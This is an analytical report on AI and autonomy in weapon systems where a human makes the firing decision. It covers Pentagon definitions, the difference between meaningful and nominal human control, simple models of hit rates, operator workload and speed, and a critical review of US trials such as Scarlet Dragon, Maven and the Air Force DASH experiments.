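# Operational advantages of advanced autonomy in weapon systems where a human makes the final firing decision

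## What it means for a person to make the firing decision

The firing decision is the act that commits a weapon to a target. In many weapons with some autonomy, a person still has to make that decision by confirming a lock, approving a strike or releasing a munition. Autonomy is the weapon's ability to do part of the job, such as navigating, spotting targets or steering to impact, without a person directing each movement. Homing missiles have had some autonomy for decades, and machine learning has more recently brought it to small, cheap drones and to the software that armies use to choose targets.

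Militaries want this autonomy because remotely flown drones tie up people and depend on a radio link that jamming, hills or distance can cut. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, count three to six people behind a single hit by an FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies using its onboard camera and that often carries explosives. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, they estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, so software that reduces either the reliance on radio or the number of people needed is very useful. But as software does more, the person may have less influence over what the weapon hits. How much influence remains depends on what happens before and after the firing decision.

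### One strike, step by step

Militaries use the term "kill chain" for the targeting sequence, which runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A drone crew follows this sequence when it hunts an armoured vehicle behind enemy lines.

First the crew has to find the vehicle. Someone watches the video from a reconnaissance drone, or automatic target recognition, which is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, can scan it and mark each candidate on the screen. Then the crew has to work out what the object is and whose it is. Software can suggest a label, such as "tank" or "truck", and compare the sighting with other reports. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report through chatbots, and CSIS lists friend-or-foe identification among Delta's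 functions. While the crew tracks the vehicle, someone picks a drone for the attack, checks that the airspace is clear and plans a route. Software can take over those jobs too.

In the crews that CSIS describes, a commander decides whether to engage and a pilot flies the drone, so even in this simple case committing the weapon takes two people. The attack drone may already be in the air when the commander decides.

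Once a person had chosen the target, the rest of the attack used to be entirely the pilot's work. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the final part of its flight after a person has chosen the target. It can finish the attack without video, which is useful because the last stretch is a bad time to lose it. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the strike destroyed the target and decide whether to send another drone. If software makes that assessment as well, the result influences the next strike.

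Automation before the firing decision determines which vehicles the commander learns about and how they are labeled, while automation after it determines whether the drone hits the intended vehicle or the one parked beside it. Even a commander who is fully attentive when deciding can therefore have little influence if the software has already narrowed the choice to one candidate or the weapon later drifts to another.

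CSIS calls target recognition and navigation assistance routine in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande are less clear about whether anyone has automated the whole sequence. They write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These terms are easy to use inconsistently.

### In, on and out of the loop

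The popular terms describe the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not strike unless a person approves. With a human on the loop, a person watches the weapon and can stop a strike, but the strike goes ahead if the person does nothing. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without anyone approving or supervising each attack.

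None of this is official American language. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy before its last revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the current glossary has no entry for it either. The official terms come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which rests on two definitions.

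An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates semi-autonomous weapons with the popular term "human in the loop", operator-supervised weapons with "human on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit any of the three, though many autonomous weapons need a senior review that semi-autonomous ones do not need.

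The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator must still decide which targets to select, but the trigger pull can be automated. Because the directive defines target selection simply as identifying a target for engagement, an operator who accepts the only candidate the software offers has selected it under that definition.

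The definition also covers some weapons that find their target only after launch. A missile may switch on its seeker in flight and lock on to whatever it detects, without human involvement at that point. It still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether such a weapon has a human "in the loop" therefore depends partly on how well the crew predicted where the enemy would be.

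These definitions may soon change. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last reissued it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Noah Tan's Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). No published revision had come to light by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 version is the latest available to the public.

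### Four acts that share a name

"A human makes the firing decision" can describe at least four different things that a person does.

| The person's act | What the person settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to impact | The exact object, almost to the last moment | Very little, while the video link holds |
| Confirming a lock | One object on the screen | Whether the weapon stays on that object |
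| Approving a line on a target list | A person, building or location, which software may have proposed | Whether the entry is right, and who is there when the weapon arrives |
| Releasing a weapon into an area | A place, a period and perhaps a type of target | Which object the weapon hits, if any |

The directive excludes munitions that the operator guides by hand, so an FPV drone that a pilot flies all the way into a truck appears to fall outside it. A weapon whose operator confirms a target lock is the standard semi-autonomous case.

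The directive applies less clearly to target lists. Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets and strike options for people to approve, and they may not count as weapon systems, which are what the directive covers. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close that gap. Bondar and Mande argue that the directive's definition depends on who selects and engages targets, and that software in a headquarters can increasingly do both. They conclude that the definition should cover "any agent" with that ability, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. The proposal is consistent with the directive's logic, but it would not settle the harder case, in which software proposes targets and a person approves them, because such a system remains semi-autonomous however briefly the person looks.

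Under the directive, a weapon released into an area can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on whether a person has chosen a "specific target group". A particular tank formation or flotilla qualifies as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A homing missile that a crew fires at one known column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that waits in the air over an area and then dives on a target), can detect and destroy radars whose exact positions nobody knew before launch. It is autonomous on the directive's wording, because the person has chosen only a kind of target and a place to look.

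Tan gives an example of how quickly that distinction can blur. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the original order. Because the tanks have moved, an order that chose a target now comes closer to choosing an area, even though the weapon hasn't changed.

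### When approval counts as control

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a machine-learning conference paper, that "human-in-the-loop" was becoming a meaningless phrase that manufacturers and militaries use to reassure the public. They said the phrase had once implied hands-on remote control but was shifting towards automated targeting in which a person presses a "go" button and has little idea what the weapon is doing or why.

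The paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues does little to test its claim about the "go" button. Its main argument is that autonomous weapons make wars politically easier to start. The introduction uses the button claim as a reason for governments to disclose more, and supports it with citations to four other works but no measurements. Measuring is hard partly because, as the paper points out, public information about these weapons is often vague about how autonomous they are and what "in the loop" means for them. Still, the claim raises the question of whether having a person press the button changes what the weapon hits, and evidence can answer that.

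Human control is nominal when the rules require a person's approval but that approval has little effect on the outcome, because the person lacks the time, the information or the real freedom to refuse. Advocates of "meaningful human control", a standard under debate since the 2010s, want the person's decision to affect the outcome, though they disagree about what the standard requires. Four conditions make it easier to check whether control is meaningful or nominal. The first three concern what the person is able to do, and the last concerns what the person does.

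Between seeing a proposed target and having to answer, the person needs at least as much time as a competent check takes. Workload matters as much as the speed of any single engagement. An officer who needs six minutes to go through a file can handle ten an hour. If thirty an hour arrive, each gets two minutes, even if no individual strike is urgent.

The person also needs some evidence about the target that has not passed through the software making the recommendation, such as raw video. A map symbol, a confidence score and a text summary that all derive from one classifier count as a single piece of evidence. The practical test is whether the person could have discovered, using only the information on hand, that the recommendation was wrong. American policy only partly meets this need. The Department of Defense calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and an interface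 that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator could have all of this, and know exactly what the weapon is doing, without having any independent evidence about the target.

A person is free to refuse only if certain technical and social conditions are met. Technically, the refusal must reach the weapon in time, which is impossible for a drone whose radio link has failed. The White House memorandum defines a similar concept, "controllability", as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Socially, refusing must not burden the person more than approving does. If an officer has to justify every rejection in writing but can approve with one click, the extra work consistently discourages the officer from using their authority to refuse.

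Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It can make a person's approval nominal even when the rules and equipment give that person the time, evidence and authority to object.

Whether reviewers ever refuse a target matters, but the number of refusals means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong, since reviewers of a nearly perfect system would have almost nothing to reject. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers refuse 10. Even if all 10 refusals were correct, the reviewers caught only a tenth of the errors and approved the other 90 wrong targets. In general, if a share *e* of the proposals is wrong and reviewers refuse a smaller share *r*, they catch at most *r*/*e* of the errors.

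A high refusal rate can also mislead. A reviewer who decided on the same 1,000 proposals by tossing a coin would refuse about 500, including about 50 of the wrong ones. This would halve the number of strikes, but about 50 of the remaining 500 would still be errors, the same one in ten as before. Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers refuse a larger share of wrong proposals than of right ones. Checking this requires a record of each proposal, the reviewer's decision and what was actually there.

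## What simple models predict about speed, hit rates and workload

Simple models can quantify what autonomy adds to a weapon. They leave out most of what happens in a war, but their assumptions are easy to see and question. They also show how improving other steps in the targeting sequence puts pressure on the person who makes the firing decision.

### Weapons per hit

Let *p* be the probability that one weapon hits its target. An attacker who fires one weapon at a time until one hits uses 1/*p* weapons on average. An attacker who fires *n* weapons together gets at least one hit with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the probability that they all miss. Both formulas assume that *p* is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent, so one miss doesn't make another more likely.

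Suppose *p* is 0.15 for a drone that a pilot steers over a bad radio link and 0.75 for a drone with terminal guidance. These values are close to those in some accounts from Ukraine.

| | *p* = 0.15 | *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Drones needed for a 90 percent chance of a hit | 15 | 2 |
| Chance of a hit with four drones | 48 percent | over 99 percent |

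The guided drone cuts the number of weapons needed per hit by a factor of five, and the reduction is even larger for an attacker who wants to be nearly sure of a hit from one salvo.

The gain depends heavily on the starting hit rate. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian drone team that hit its target on 43 percent of sorties. Raising that rate to 75 percent would cut the drones launched per hit from 2.3 to 1.3, a useful gain but far less than fivefold. Guidance also can't help drones that never take off, and about a quarter of those the team received had a technical fault that kept them on the ground. If nobody could repair those, the team would need 1.8 delivered drones to make the 1.3 launches required per hit.

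Jamming makes it doubtful that each drone's result is independent of the others. Enemy jammers brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties, and while they were on, flying became "effectively impossible". A crew that has just lost a drone to a jammer will probably lose the next one the same way. Suppose a jammer stops every drone on four missions out of five, while on the fifth there is no jamming and each drone hits with probability 0.75. The average hit rate is still 0.15, but a crew that launches 15 drones on one mission has a 20 percent chance of at least one hit, instead of the 91 percent it would have if the results were independent. With only two drones, its chance would be 19 percent.

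*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) gives a formula that includes this kind of shared failure. If *c* is the probability of a failure that affects every shot, and *k* is the probability that one interceptor destroys the warhead when no such failure occurs, then *n* interceptors destroy it with probability (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ]. In the jamming example, *c* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.75. Firing more interceptors raises only the second factor, so the probability of destroying the warhead cannot exceed 1 − *c*. Wilkening's shared failures include losing track of a warhead and mistaking it for a decoy. A defence needs a 0.98 probability of destroying each warhead to have a 67 percent chance of stopping all 20, assuming that the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others. If shared failures affect more than 2 percent of the warheads,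 no number of interceptors will reach that goal.

Terminal guidance can lower *c*, because jamming the radio link does not stop a drone that finishes the attack without it. In the example, cutting *c* from 0.8 to 0.1 would raise the chance of a hit with two drones from 19 to 84 percent. But drones that run the same software share its faults, and a decoy that fools one may well fool the rest.

Shared faults can stay hidden through many tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a test of an American interceptor that reportedly failed because of a battery problem. It apparently affected every interceptor of two types, yet it had not appeared in their other tests, which were less demanding. In war, interceptors can also face problems that nobody planned. In 1991, Iraq's poorly built missiles swerved and shed fragments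 as they fell. Wilkening puts the Patriot interceptor's chance of a kill per shot at 0.09 to 0.25, possibly lower, which is well below the original estimates.

In these formulas, *p* is the chance of hitting whatever object the person or the software picked. If that object is the wrong vehicle, a rise in *p* from 0.15 to 0.75 makes each launch five times as likely to hit it.

An error in the target's location has a similar effect. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) gives an example with four weapons, each of which destroys anything within 7.5 units of where it lands. The error in the target's estimated position has a standard deviation of 7.5 units in each direction, while each weapon's own scatter is only 1 unit. A single shot has about a 39 percent chance of destroying the target, so four independent shots would have an 86 percent chance. But if the attacker aims all four at the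 same point, they land close together and may all miss, and the chance is just under half. Aiming them at the corners of a suitable square raises it to 80 percent. An attacker who is unsure of the target's location therefore does better to spread the weapons out, which makes the firing decision closer to choosing an area than an object.

### Machines per person

CSIS counts three to six people behind each FPV hit, which is far from one person running many drones. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that one person can run effectively "fan-out", and they estimate it as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. If a drone can work unattended for nine minutes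 and then needs one minute of attention, the person can serve nine others before the first needs help again, which makes ten in all.

The formula assumes that the machines are identical and need help one at a time, and that the operator never rests. Ten drones that each need one minute of attention in every ten would keep the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of drones to seven.

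Even seven is too many if the drones often have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell calculate fan-out by dividing neglect time by the sum of interaction time and waiting time, then adding one. With an average wait of two minutes, fan-out falls from ten drones to 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four. A drone may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person has lost awareness of it and doesn't know that it needs help.

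Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them military officers or cadets, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits from lost awareness 264 seconds. People forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. In the busier of two scenarios, counting the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four software versions people used. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the ranking of the delays is more reliable than their measured lengths.

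One version of the software looked ahead for busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. In the busier scenario, the people who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds, which put the human on the loop. Even with that version, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent because people still had to notice when a plan needed changing.

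The number of robots a person can run also depends on how long that person is willing to leave each one alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run. The larger the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate of it, the further the actual number fell below the potential one. In the earlier example, a cautious operator who checks each drone after four minutes instead of nine can run only five drones instead of ten.

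Even with better autonomy, a person has to work out what a robot is doing and what surrounds it each time they switch to it. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining this context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If the robot is a weapon, the person also needs this context to help them judge a target.

Interaction time for a weapon includes the firing decision, but the fan-out formula has no term for how well the person makes it. If a competent check takes three minutes and a drone has nine minutes of neglect time, the fan-out is four. If the person spends one minute per target, the fan-out is ten. The operator could save those two minutes by using a display that presents the evidence faster or by skipping most of the check, and the fan-out would be the same.

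The gains in accuracy and workload also multiply. A pilot who steers one drone at a time on ten-minute missions makes six attacks an hour and, with *p* at 0.15, gets about one hit. A person who runs ten guided drones makes 60 attacks an hour and, with *p* at 0.75, gets 45 hits if there are enough targets. Hits rise fiftyfold and firing decisions tenfold, which leaves an average of one minute for each decision.

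### The person as the bottleneck

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967, describes how speeding up one part of a process affects the total time. If a targeting sequence contains *H* minutes of human decision and *M* minutes of other steps, making the other steps *s* times faster cuts the total from *H* + *M* to *H* + *M*/*s*, which stays above *H* however large *s* becomes.

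If a 60-minute sequence includes ten minutes of human decision, making the other 50 minutes 50 times faster cuts the total to 11 minutes, ten of which are still the human decision. Even infinitely fast machines would save only one more minute, so any larger improvement has to come from shortening the human decision. Cutting it from ten minutes to one would have saved 15 percent of the original 60 minutes, but would save 82 percent of the remaining 11.

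Gains in performance put pressure on the person making the firing decision. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that militaries under operational pressure increasingly see human judgment as a bottleneck to remove rather than a safeguard to preserve. It calls for doctrine to specify where software must show commanders competing hypotheses, other possible targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows decisions. By contrast, the US Army War College's War Room worries about human delays, which it argues will tend to "severely degrade" performance as more sensors, masses of autonomous systems and more complex networks speed up targeting.

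The saving is nine minutes in both cases, so the percentages make hurrying look more valuable than it is. Whether nine minutes matter depends on what the target can do in that time and on whether the commander wants one strike sooner or more strikes per day. Adding officers allows more strikes per day without shortening anyone's deliberation, but it does little to speed up a single urgent strike, which still has to wait for one officer to decide.

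The model also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that speeding up the machines leaves the human step unchanged. Either assumption can fail. A reviewer can start on the file while a drone is still on its way, so part of the review adds no delay. But software that finds more candidates gives the reviewer more to do.

The human decision is also not always the slowest step in a strike. Jajcay reports about 15 minutes from request to impact in the best conditions, whereas a good mortar crew could hit a target in under five. His team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency and could be grounded for hours while its own side's jammers were running, and a faster firing decision would not have shortened either delay.

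### When an adversary's speed forces a faster decision

The argument from speed is that an enemy who automates will act sooner, so a side with a slow human step will lose unless it shortens or removes that step. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* adds that people used to carry out the whole kill chain because nothing else could, so their place in it now needs its own justification. The weak point of the argument from speed is its assumption that delay is always a disadvantage.

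*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Applied to targeting, scarcity is inherent when the threat sets the deadline and induced when the deadline comes from how an army has chosen to work. The paper argues that people may lose meaningful control over decision-support software in both situations, partly because time pressure can trigger cognitive biases. The remedies differ, though, because an army can relax a deadline it set itself.

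Missile defence is the clearest case of inherent scarcity. A missile that appears 40 kilometres away and travels at one kilometre per second arrives in 40 seconds. If the defender needs 15 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the missile, 10 seconds remain for the decision. A slow decision can also leave no time for a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, a defender who has time to fire, look and fire again if necessary stops 91 percent of missiles and uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per missile. Without time for the second look, the defender must either fire two interceptors at once every time or fire one and stop only 70 percent.

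Cowen and Williams (2021), of the human factors engineering company Monterey Technologies, consider this problem for hypersonic weapons in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* They favour requiring active consent over letting a system proceed unless someone objects, except when the available time is close to zero, because consent keeps the operator engaged and so reduces automation bias. They give no measured decision times.

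In that exception, a person can still decide earlier by setting the conditions under which the system may fire and choosing when to switch it on. For combat at machine speed, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose in *War Elephants* that trained operators instead watch for patterns in how autonomous weapons behave. This may reveal a system that is going wrong, but a person no longer decides on each target separately. Missile defence may leave no alternative because the attack is already on its way, but it is a poor model for most strikes because an attacker often chooses when to strike.

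Targets that move lie in between. Suppose a missile launcher is equally likely to leave in any given minute, and stays for 30 minutes on average after someone spots it. A 60-minute sequence reaches it in time in 14 percent of cases, and an 11-minute sequence in 69 percent. Cutting the human decision in the 11-minute sequence from ten minutes to one raises that to 94 percent. Saving those nine minutes can therefore help a lot, but the harm from hurrying depends on how many more errors the reviewer lets through.

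To illustrate the trade-off between review speed and accuracy, suppose that ten of 100 proposed targets are wrong. A ten-minute review would catch eight of the wrong targets, a one-minute review would catch two, and neither would reject any of the right ones. The other steps in the sequence take one minute in total, and every weapon hits if its target is still there.

| Target | Strikes after a ten-minute review | Strikes after a one-minute review |
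|---|---|---|
| Stays 30 minutes on average | 62 right, 1 wrong | 84 right, 7 wrong |
| Never moves | 90 right, 2 wrong | 90 right, 8 wrong |

Shortening the review adds 22 correct strikes and six wrong ones against launchers. A commander who is losing troops to those launchers might accept that, depending on what the wrong objects are. Against fixed targets, a shorter review adds six wrong strikes and no correct ones. The catch rates are invented, and different rates would change the number of added wrong strikes. But shortening the review does not increase correct strikes on targets that cannot leave, whatever the rates are.

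The best argument for speed is how the enemy responds to it. Launcher crews who know that a strike takes an hour can risk staying in place for a while, but once strikes take 11 minutes they have good reason to move sooner. If their average stay drops to five minutes, the 11-minute sequence catches them only 11 percent of the time, while a two-minute sequence would catch them 67 percent of the time. The attacker at first chose to work faster, but the enemy's movements now set a real deadline. This applies only to targets that can move or hide.

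An attack on a bridge or an ammunition depot can usually wait, though even a fixed target can be urgent, such as a runway from which aircraft are about to take off. Buildings are harder to classify because a person inside may leave. The deadline depends on whether the commander wants to hit the building or the person, which can be unclear if the file lists only an address.

When targets are fixed, a shortage of review time comes mostly from staffing rather than the enemy's speed. A campaign that plans 120 such strikes a day needs 20 hours of review at ten minutes each, which three people can cover in eight-hour shifts. If it instead assigns one person for two hours, each target gets one minute.

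## Trials and military exercises

The figures in the models above were mostly invented, but trials can produce measured ones by having people do the same job with and without software. The US military has published results from several exercises and experiments since 2020. The results are mostly about speed, and the detailed accounts include no figure for how many of the software's bad proposals people caught.

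### Twenty people in place of two thousand

In late 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters whose units deploy quickly to crises, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers find possible targets, check them, assign them to firing units and shoot at practice targets. They use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines sensor feeds and marks objects of interest. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) wrote that the corps, using roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

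Probasco gives no source for the comparison, and none of the study's 29 endnotes supports it. Probasco also doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of strikes that hit the right thing. Under an agreement with the corps, the research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched one development exercise and received system data from the corps. That access suited a study mainly about how the corps got the software built, but it doesn't let readers check the figure.

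The two numbers may also cover different groups of staff. Probasco puts the 20 people "in" the corps' targeting cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which could include analysts and support staff working elsewhere. The 2003 cell was also working in a real war, while the corps' cell was working in exercises, with company engineers beside the soldiers. Probasco doesn't say whether the 20 include those engineers.

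A large saving is plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said in an interview quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of all 2,000 people, and software did all of the gathering, the analysis would still need 60 people, three times as many as the corps used. The rest of the saving would have to come from faster analysis, an easier task or a different way of counting.

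Other publications have repeated the claim without adding evidence. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* changed "performance" to "the same workload". CSIS calls the figure the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains and quotes Probasco as the source.

Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. Twenty people sharing that work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision. If only five of them had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds per decision.

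### From 743 minutes to less than one

Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said at a conference in August 2024 that a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in December 2020, and under a minute by 2024 (MeriTalk, 2024). In that first exercise, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank in the open on an army base. The system sent the target's data to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank.

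This compares a first attempt, which took 743 minutes, with a process that the corps had practised and improved for almost four years. The first attempt already used an algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding AI. Cogbill described the early exercises as "a pickup game" among whichever units wanted to train. Much of the gain may therefore have come from getting the services' computers to exchange data, which doesn't require target-recognition software.

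The measure also leaves out whether the target was the right one. In a war, an inflatable tank would be a decoy, and hitting it would waste a missile. A real tank crew would also try to hide.

Tech Brew reports that in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts about 84 percent, so the software was wrong about two and a half times as often. It could still be valuable for searching images that analysts would never have time to open, as long as someone checked what it found.

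The comparison does not measure how accurate analysts are after they see the software's label. Their accuracy would fall to 60 percent if they accepted every label and stay at 84 percent if they ignored the labels. Labels improve accuracy only if analysts can tell which ones to trust. Trials of aided target recognition, in which software suggests a label and a person decides, could measure this directly, but no 2026 trial with published accuracy figures had been found by early December. The 2024 figures may also be out of date, since CSIS writes that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

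Some evidence suggests that soldiers in the exercises did not simply defer to the software. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. They were free to reject the software's output and had enough information to know when they should.

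But they also had the developers nearby. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, and the companies' engineers taught soldiers to use the system and collected their complaints. Some engineers deployed abroad with the corps, so this help isn't limited to exercises. Still, a unit that meets a new kind of camouflage during a battle may have to wait for a fix, and may not notice the problem at all if nobody can inspect what it hit.

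### People against software in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published direct comparisons from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked with developers on prototype tools for two weeks. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes the programme's leader at the time as saying that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time" and improve decisions.

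The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, covered one step of the targeting sequence, choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided and built tools to help them. People using the tools then competed with people working without them. Henley, writing for an Air Force wing's public affairs office in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and about as accurately as people.

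Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, was more guarded in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, saying that not all of the software's options were viable. In one kind of error, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

In the third experiment, in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a drifting Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the main results.

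| | DASH 2: choosing a weapon | DASH 3: planning a course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Time, people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Number of options | 3 from people, 10 from software | More from at least one tool than from people |
| Quality of options | Software about as accurate as people | 48 percent valid from people, 97 percent from the best tool |

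These accounts don't give the number of participants or identify who judged whether an option was valid. Their figures for the number of options in the second experiment are also hard to reconcile. Claude gives ten against three, a little over three times as many, while Henley reports 30 times as many. Claude may have been describing a typical problem and Henley the total output.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person with the same hour would have three minutes per problem and would have to review about 100 options a minute to see them all. In practice, the software would have to select a few options for the person to review, and its ranking would determine most of what the person considered.

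The software's eight seconds also exclude the time a person needs to check its options. If an officer took one minute to check each of the ten, the whole job would take just over ten minutes instead of 16, a saving of 37 percent rather than 99 percent. An officer who stopped at the first acceptable option would save more. One who took the top option without checking it would save nearly all of the 16 minutes, but would also fire any unsuitable weapons the software had put first.

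In the third experiment, the 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers all the options people produced. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best team, or the average tool with the average team. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but some problems involved ships or electronic warfare, and one participant was an airman with two years' training. Participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

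The people and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents and spreadsheets. But the company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data beforehand and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. The software's time of under a minute does not include this preparation. In a war, someone would have to repeat it whenever the data arrived in a new format.

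Even so, the best tools had an advantage in the experiment because they retained the whole briefing, while people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it. Staff in wartime regularly face problems they haven't trained for, so testing on unfamiliar problems is fair. But the experiment can't establish how software compares with experienced planners doing their usual work.

The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, as events such as airfield closures and delays. The third experiment may therefore not have tested the kind of error Claude described in the second, where cloud made a particular weapon unsuitable.

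The 97 percent also covers only the production of courses of action, which in the Air Force's scheme is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only 67 percent of the finished plans would be free of error. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

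People are supposed to catch such errors, but the published comparison rates people's options against the software's, so it doesn't measure how well they do this. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. An officer who fixed the flaws in such a plan would improve on the software's work, but would quickly approve a bad plan if they didn't notice them. Nguyen also said that working with the tools had increased her trust in them, which is good only if she also became better at telling their good plans from their bad ones.

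The Air Force has continued the series, and a round in May 2026 combined several AI tools, according to DefenseScoop. This begins to address the problem of linked steps. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the service saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software. Repeating experiments helps only if the military uses the results. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces.

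### Uncrewed aircraft beside crewed fighters

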